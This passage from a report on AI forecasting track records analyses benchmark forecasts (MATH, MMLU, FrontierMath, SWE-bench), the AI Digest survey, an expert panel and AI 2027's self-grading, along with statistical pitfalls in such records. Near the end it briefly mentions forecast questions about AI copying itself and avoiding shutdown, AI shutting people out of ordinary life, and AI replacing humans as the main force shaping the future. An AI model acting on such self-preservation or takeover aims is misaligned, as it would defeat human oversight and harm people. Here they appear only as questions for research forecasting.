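| Average of all four | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average without the olympiad | 12.2% | 30.0% |

The institute appears to mean the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one. If so, subtracting the averages from 50% gives signed errors of +0.40 for the superforecasters and +0.25 for the experts, on the scale Prieto used for the Metaculus tournament. The corresponding error on Prieto's benchmark questions was +0.13.

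The Forecasting Research Institute plots the olympiad forecasts as years in which AI would win gold, so the question was about a date. It could be among the 38 resolved questions only because AI had already won gold, which is an example of early-resolution bias. The MATH and MMLU questions, by contrast, were about scores in 2024 and would have resolved whatever the scores were. Leaving out the olympiad question lowers the signed errors only slightly, to +0.38 and +0.20, so the underestimate does not depend on it.

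Early resolution also does not easily explain the olympiad result. If forecasters correctly give each milestone a 2.3% chance of arriving by a certain date, it takes more than 40 such milestones to expect one arrival. The tournament had many pending questions, but few seem to have been about whether an AI milestone would arrive by a given date.

The three remaining questions are a small sample, however. If their outcomes were independent, calibrated forecasters would average 12.2% or less on them about 0.8% of the time, and 30.0% or less about 12% of the time. But all three depended on the quality of the best language models. If that made them effectively one question, those chances would be roughly 12% and 30%. The true chances are somewhere between these two sets of figures, which makes the evidence of miscalibration fairly good for the superforecasters but weak for the experts.

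### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's contest shows how much depends on a question's date and rules. He and his research group opened it in August 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) and Something Something v2 (video understanding). Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payments for the later dates.

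Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. Forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Progress was also faster than forecast on MMLU and somewhat faster on video, but somewhat slower on the altered images.

The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on technical writing. Google published the score on the day the question resolved, which Steinhardt thought was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if he had set the question to resolve a day earlier, on 29 June, the forecast would have been almost 6 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low.

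A benchmark on which systems still do badly is prone to errors of this shape. With the record at 7%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.7 points, but it could be too low by more than 80. This asymmetry can make even good forecasts look cautious. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance that the best score on some test will be 8% and a 10% chance that a breakthrough will lift it to 50%. Her median forecast is 8%, but the average outcome over many such questions is

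0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 50 = 12.2%

Her mean error, measured from the median, is +4.2 points. Benchmark designers prefer tests that current systems fail, so a question set built from new benchmarks will contain many lopsided forecasts like hers.

That doesn't excuse the Hypermind forecasters, who put almost no probability on a score near 50%. The platform was partly to blame, because it limited how widely they could spread their forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider spread would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The June 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for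 2026.

#### The second year

Steinhardt then encouraged researchers to put their own expectations in writing, and did so himself. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, described an hour with his research group in which they listed possible sources of improvement, looked up past rates of progress and combined the results. His forecasts came out close to those of the Metaculus community. These are the median forecasts for both years, with those for June 2023 as they stood in July 2022:

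| Test and date | Hypermind | Metaculus | Steinhardt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | – | – | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | – | – | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 74% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 83% | 82% | 86.4% |

For 2023, Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated both scores, and the MMLU score fell far outside the range they considered likely. Metaculus and Steinhardt slightly overestimated the MATH score and slightly underestimated the MMLU score. Someone who concluded from the 2022 results that benchmark forecasts need a large upward correction would have made the Metaculus forecast for MATH worse by applying one.

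The small error on MATH depended on which results the question allowed. The result of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The same research included a method of choosing among many answers that scored about 80%, but *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) excluded it because it used training data that the question did not allow. If it had counted, Metaculus and Steinhardt would have underestimated progress on MATH as well.

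Steinhardt's research group had released MATH, he had commissioned the Hypermind forecasts, and he judged ambiguous cases on a question he was also forecasting, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". The strict reading of the MATH rules made him look more accurate, though the rule predated his forecast. The result was 3.4 points below his median, while the excluded score would have been about 7 points above it.

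### The same tests in several records

Hypermind, Metaculus and the XPT all asked about MATH and MMLU, so they are not three separate demonstrations that forecasters underestimate AI. Metaculus copied the Hypermind questions, said that they should resolve identically, and explained that it was asking because the 2022 results had fallen well outside the forecasters' intervals. The XPT asked about the same two tests for 2024 and 2030.

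Metaculus therefore chose its questions because of an earlier error. Choosing questions this way biases a track record mainly if forecasters repeat their mistakes. Metaculus forecasters seem to have learned from theirs, since their errors for 2023 were small and in opposite directions.

The Hypermind contest and the XPT also shared at least one forecaster, a commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* who skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. One XPT participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, which they raised after Minerva's result became known. If the institute had scored those early forecasts, its finding that forecasters were too cautious would have been even stronger.

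The MMLU and MATH outcomes also shared a cause. GPT-4 set the MMLU record of 86.4%, as a reader noted in the comments on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, and a version of the same model set the MATH record. One laboratory's success therefore raised both records and affected the accuracy of every forecast about them.

There is a standard way to estimate how much such overlap costs. If n errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

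n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ρ = 0.5, ten errors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than two. Nobody has measured ρ for these questions, so the figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. But adding another platform's forecasts of MATH to the record clearly contributes much less than adding a test that depends on something else.

The olympiad gold medal also appears in two records. It produced the largest surprise of the four benchmark questions in the XPT, but it did not resolve the Metaculus question, which required an open-source system.

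### Climate technology and simple rules

Forecasters in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, overestimating its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

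These results count against the idea that forecasters underestimate new technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts look more accurate on AI, where they gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but less accurate on climate technology. Two technologies are too few to show whether AI experts understood their field unusually well, or whether specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subjects and AI happened to be the one where optimism was justified.

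The results may also depend on who took part. One reader discussing the tournament's first results pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Steinhardt also suspected that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than experts in general.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

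Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule and none that they beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

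The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmark questions, because actual scores exceeded the participants' median forecasts and the rule would have predicted even lower scores. It did well overall because so many of the questions were about other subjects. In a tournament made up mostly of AI benchmark questions, the same forecasters would probably have outperformed the rule.

Trend rules are harder to judge because someone has to choose where the trend begins. The day before Minerva's result, the trend on MATH was nearly flat. A few weeks later, Steinhardt calculated that extending the average gain since March 2021 would give 85.1% for June 2023, 15.5 points above the actual result of 69.6%. His own forecast was 71%, because he assumed progress would slow to about 60% of its earlier pace. He based that assumption on how other benchmarks had developed, so his forecast relied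 on judgement as well as the trend.

### Long-run views and the questions for 2030

The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. This is partly because luck strongly affects scores from 38 questions, and such random noise pulls correlations towards zero. Even a perfect measure of short-run accuracy would have only limited bearing on the broad forecasts, and these short-run questions had hardly separated the two camps.

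The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and covers more of AI's effects on the world. It includes questions on American spending on computer research and development, the share of working-age people in rich countries who are in the labour force, and the share of the American economy from software and information services. Many things besides AI affect these numbers, just as the stock market slump affected Alphabet's share price in the Metaculus tournament.

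Participants also forecast when the first advanced AI would become publicly known, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters gave YES a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. A YES would favour the experts by a factor of nine, the ratio of the two probabilities, while a NO would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09.

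## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 on newer benchmarks

The people who underestimated MATH and MMLU scores in 2022 had not yet seen ChatGPT. Later forecasters, who had seen it and answered questions about harder tests, have a more mixed record.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over coding and reach superintelligence during 2027. The survey tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", as Epoch AI put it, so its questions cover what matters in that worldview. About half concern benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest dangers, revenue and public opinion.

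The AI Digest recruited most of the 421 forecasters through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, at least a decade earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. These are the median forecasts and the outcomes:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
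|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | low | 60% | yes |
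| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | medium | 30% | yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | medium | 40% | annulled |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level | low | 65% | yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

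Where the table gives two starting values, the second comes from OpenAI's o3 model. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means performance equal to the starting code, and 1 means performance equal to human experts.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the mean signed error is +6.6 points, so progress was somewhat faster than forecast. Most of this error comes from Cybench, without which the mean is +2.1. If the survey had left out both Cybench and OSWorld, the mean would have been −3.2, and the same forecasters would have appeared to overestimate progress.

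Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters wrote and found two likely reasons for the forecasting error on Cybench. Some stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating past scores. Many also expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well at hacking invites scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters instead expected laboratories to tune their models to the test. Epoch AI thought this expectation was broadly right and was puzzled that the score reached only 81%.

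The outcomes are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The maintainers of OSWorld also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores aren't strictly comparable. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but the review had no results for them.

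The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the eventual score. It combined forecasts made a few weeks apart, before and after OpenAI announced o3. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

All three risk levels that could be checked went up, for a mean signed error of +0.48. If the outcomes were independent and the median probabilities correct, all three would rise about 12% of the time, and more often if the levels tend to rise together. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question about it could not be scored. If it had resolved NO, the mean would have been +0.26. OpenAI sets these levels itself, so forecasters were partly predicting how a company would judge its own products.

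The largest miss was on revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had applied the same growth to the correct figure, the median would have been about $21.8 billion and the error about 40% smaller. The remaining error reflects a real underestimate of growth, since revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

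Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with 58% for revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later.

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, started a monthly survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy took part in at least one of the first three rounds, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

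Each round has five or six questions on investment, capabilities, adoption, effects on society or broad scenarios. The organisers take ideas for questions from research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of prominent AI figures, their own earlier work, an advisory board and the panelists. In the first round, for example, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The organisers turned the answers into a list, and in the next round they asked how many experts would still consider each limitation serious in 2030.

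Every panelist gets the same questions, and answering one can never reduce their chance of a prize, so they have no incentive to skip the hard ones. The organisers still drop some questions, including one about AI in school lessons that they excluded because panelists had read it in opposite ways. Where no reliable data exist, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date, so the same group of people will supply both the forecasts and the outcomes.

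Most questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have resolved. The early results on benchmarks make the panel look much too cautious. In the first round, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd is a panelist and was more optimistic than most, but his near-term forecast was also too low, at 32% compared with an actual score of 40% at the end of 2025.

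The AI Digest's forecasters predicted that 40% almost exactly. On the same benchmark, they look accurate and the panel looks to have greatly underestimated progress, though the panel was forecasting five years ahead and they were forecasting only one.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The paper that introduced it, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reported that the best model solved none of the hard ones without external tools. In the November and December 2025 forecasting round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and cited the MATH, MMLU and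 QuALITY results from its earlier tournament as further evidence.

A reader pointed out in the comments that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The expert forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three. Expressing that miss as a percentage makes it sound more precise than it is. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15 problems. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two scores may not refer to the same set.

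The panel also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. At a success rate of 80%, the record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

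From that day on, the experts' forecast could be too high by at most 18 minutes, but there was no similar limit on how far it could be too low. The public's forecast was already too low.

Early-resolution bias affects all three questions because each is about a record. A record can pass a forecast years before the forecast date, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until that date. The miss on FrontierMath is too large and came too early to dismiss as a result of this bias. However, it is evidence only about FrontierMath, and the panel's average error across all its questions won't be known until the slower ones resolve.

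Some results can also take years to confirm. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years.

The panelists underestimated how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025, but they may have overestimated how fast that share would grow. Most expected about 4%, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. The organisers had shown them a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the study it came from implies about 4.1%. If these figures are comparable, AI use grew by about 40%, while the panelists expected it to double.

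### From launch to saturation

Most benchmarks start with low scores, since designers prefer tests that current systems fail. Once a benchmark is well known, developers work directly on raising their scores. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to push up the score. Eventually the scores get close to the maximum.

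A question can open at any point in this sequence, and its opening date limits the possible errors. Suppose the record is R when the question opens, the highest attainable score is M, and the forecast is f. The outcome has to lie between R and M, so the signed error has to lie between

R − f and M − f

Here are those limits for the AI Digest survey, using the scores after o3 and assuming that a perfect score was possible. On RE-Bench the estimated maximum is 1.82.

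| Benchmark | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | −0.49 | +0.72 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −16.3 | +12 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | −27 | +38 | +20 |
| OSWorld | −35.5 | +40 | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | −16 | +60 | +0.7 |

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark where forecasters had more room to guess too high than too low, and the only one where they guessed too high. A perfect score was probably out of reach there, too. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, which would cut the highest possible error to between +2 and +7. All the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median forecast of 88% for a single model.

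A good forecaster can avoid bias by taking limits like these into account. But many people forecast by extending the latest gain, and then whether their forecasts are too low or too high depends on the benchmark's age. Todd blames some of his own misses on not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

In a hypothetical example, AI improves at a steady rate. Its odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, so its scores follow an S-shaped curve. A forecaster sees the score rise from 5% to 12.5% in the first year, and from then on she predicts that each year's gain will equal the previous year's.

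| Score now | Her forecast for next year | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 20.0% | 28.0% | +8.0 |
| 28.0% | 43.5% | 51.4% | +7.9 |
| 51.4% | 74.8% | 74.2% | −0.6 |
| 74.2% | 97.0% | 88.7% | −8.3 |

If AI progressed at a constant speed, a forecaster who never changed her method would still look too cautious on a new benchmark and too bold on an old one. On a platform that asked only about new benchmarks, forecasters would therefore appear to underestimate AI. Question writers prefer the new benchmarks that she misjudges, so the selection of questions is correlated with her error.

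How many benchmarks are near the end of the curve? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. To measure this they take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divide it by the uncertainty of that gap to get R_norm, and calculate

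S = exp(−R_norm²)

which is close to 1 when the top scores bunch together. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high or very high saturation.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that combined all the factors. Benchmarks with more citations were also more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age. How often developers reported a benchmark made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that years of repeated optimisation lead to saturation, but their data can't establish the cause.

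The sample of 60 benchmarks mostly leaves out tests that researchers tried briefly and abandoned, because any benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five such reports, and all 60 needed a reasonably current leaderboard. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore describes the kind of benchmark that people write forecasting questions about better than it describes benchmarks in general.

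The index can also be high when scores still have plenty of room to rise. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the best model scores 50% and the fifth best 48%. To keep very large tests from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of items, here 20, as the effective size. The uncertainty of the gap is then about 16 points, R_norm is 0.13, and the index is 0.98, which counts as very high saturation, even though the best score could still double. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call it stagnation if the models are stuck well below the real ceiling. The distinction matters to forecasters because scores on a stagnant benchmark, unlike those already at the ceiling, can jump when a new type of model appears.

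Attention also raises record scores because more systems take the test. Suppose every model has a 20% chance of solving each of 15 problems. One model has a 16% chance of getting five or more right. If ten equally good models take the test and their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still raises the expected best score.

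Some panelists made this point about ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat this standard by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent as saying that, with new systems tested every two weeks, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the respondent's logic is sound, and an early date can reflect a view about the benchmark more than about AI.

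### How AI 2027 graded itself

*AI 2027* contained many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared those for 2025 with what happened. They calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65. They raised this to around 0.75 in a note added in July, and Todd, citing another update from the group, gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

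The scenario's predictions covered the same year and some of the same benchmarks, but AI progressed more slowly than they forecast. The scenario had the score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

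The overall figure depends on the weights, as it did in the Metaculus tournament. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 0.58 to 0.66 by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they considered these figures a worse guide.

One result also depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon for coding tasks grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model. The graph they originally published contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the time horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

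The scenario's figures for how much AI speeds up AI research were too high for the end of 2025. Its authors now think this was mainly because they overestimated the speed-up at the start of that year. As with the survey's revenue figure, the error came from a wrong starting point and had little to do with how fast things changed.

The predictions are also far from independent, because they all describe one imagined future. If the authors misjudged its overall pace, many predictions would fail together. The authors also graded their own predictions, although they published them and the outcomes in a spreadsheet that others can check.

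They then used the result to recalibrate the scenario's timeline, in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, their adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

#### Opposite errors from the same events

Suppose a benchmark score is 20%. A cautious panel expects it to reach 35% in a year, it reaches 75% in a fast scenario, and the actual result is 55%. That result is 20 points above the panel's forecast and 20 points below the scenario's. The score rose by 35 points, which is more than twice the rise the panel expected and 64% of the rise in the scenario. Reports that AI is "ahead of expert forecasts" and "behind *AI 2027*" can therefore both be right.

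The two kinds of forecast also report different statistics. The panel gives medians, but Todd points out that *AI 2027* represented its authors' most likely path, the mode, which comes earlier than their median. The median is later because waiting times have a long tail of late dates.

The most likely date for a milestone can be much earlier than the median date. Suppose the waiting time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of four years and a standard deviation that corresponds to a factor of 2.2. The most likely date is then about 2.1 years away, and the milestone has a 79% chance of arriving after it. Milestones would usually arrive later than in a scenario built from such dates, even if every probability behind it were correct. Testing whether the forecasters were overconfident about speed would require scoring their medians instead.

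Even so, a fast scenario can be too slow. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The superforecasters on the panel also guessed too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

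## Question sets built to be informative or representative

Most questions in these records exist because somebody found the topic interesting and the answer easy to check. People can also design a question set to be informative or representative. The answer to an informative question would change a forecast of the distant event that matters. A representative set matches the mix of questions to which someone wants to apply the record.

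A question set can be representative without being informative, or the reverse. A random sample of 100 questions from all those that forecasters could answer about next year's benchmark scores is representative of benchmark questions. But if both sides of a dispute about the long run expect the same scores, the results can't settle it, as with many questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Questions about whether AI will cause various disasters by 2030 can be informative, since a single YES could change many people's minds about the risk of extinction. But errors on such questions are a poor guide to how forecasters do on AI in general.

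### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in world population below 5,000. They then listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot. They picked the best candidate, gave their new probability of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a sequence of events with an updated probability of extinction for each.

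Staff at the institute turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will shut many people in some country out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The staff also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain. This makes a question more informative but worsens the expected Brier score, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

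The interviews produced a different mix of topics from the one on forecasting platforms. Harm caused by AI made up 20% of the topic labels that the researchers gave their own questions, compared with 7% of the labels for platform questions. Progress and investment in AI made up 36% of the labels for the researchers' questions and 48% for platform questions.

The interview questions are not a representative set. The institute found most of its experts through its funder and its own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. Interviewers also noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than likelier, duller ones.

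### The value of information

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters how likely each candidate event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it happened. They then calculated how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty of a probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If U is the distant event and c is the candidate event, the value of information is

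H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U given c)) + (1 − P(c)) × H(P(U given not c))]

The Forecasting Research Institute gives figures for a typical good question in a related study. Someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and the chance of the candidate event at 20%. If the event happens, she will lower the chance of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. (The average of these, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal her present 25%.) The three uncertainties are 0.811 bits now, 0.335 if the event happens and 0.878 if it doesn't. The value of information is therefore

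0.811 − (0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878) = 0.042 bits

Dividing by 0.811 gives 5.2%. Learning the answer to this question is worth about a twentieth as much to her as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. This percentage can be compared across people who start from very different probabilities.

### The test against popular questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 interview questions with ten questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which they chose mainly because many people had answered them. Seven or eight superforecasters rated each question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions averaged about 1.2% of the maximum value and the platform questions about 0.12%. The researchers report that the interview questions were nine times more informative (p = .025). Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00%. The gap was slightly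 larger for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, but it could be due to chance (p = .10).

Eight people is a very small sample, and one person's answer strongly affected the result. This person gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of ordinary life in the way described above, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That answer scores 25% of the maximum, because half of the extinction risk this person sees comes from scenarios in which that event happens. Without that answer, the average for the interview questions with the 2030 deadline drops to about 0.8%, still more than six times the platform average.

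The same eight forecasters had helped to choose which of the 75 questions to test. They had spent about a minute giving each question a rough rating, and the researchers used these ratings, along with some from colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to choose most of the shortlist. The platform questions were not filtered in this way, so the comparison favours the interviews. The size of the advantage is unclear because the quick ratings only weakly predicted the later ones. The highest-scoring question, about AI killing more than a million people, had initially failed the filter. But a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from those with low ratings, scored 0.02%, below seven of the ten platform questions.

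How informative a question seems also depends on who is asked. The superforecasters in the test put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. Among them, a popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 scored only 0.14%. The same question scored 4.2% among four experts who were more worried about AI, higher than the experts' average score for nine of the 11 interview questions they rated. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask the experts about most of the platform questions, so the result may not hold for those questions.

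A deeper problem is that the measure relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Forecasters found these predictions hard, and a forecaster's first answers often contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives an event a 10% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if it happens, can't consistently put the overall risk of extinction below 5%. Forecasters' views also changed for other reasons. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their probability of extinction about fourfold, one from 1% to 4.2%, although the questions still had years to run. The institute could ask the forecasters again after 2030 to see whether they changed their minds as they had expected.

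### People who disagree about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would bring opponents closer together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

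One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Opponents did not disagree strongly about near-term economic effects or progress in many AI capabilities, although people often discuss these topics and they make up much of the scored record.

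The sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of harmful behaviour or the development of lethal technologies. The worried group cared more about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median date of 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

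This finding is about catastrophe and is based on 22 people and the questions they thought of. Benchmark scores and economic data could still be informative for two people who agree about the danger but disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Questions written by rule or by machine

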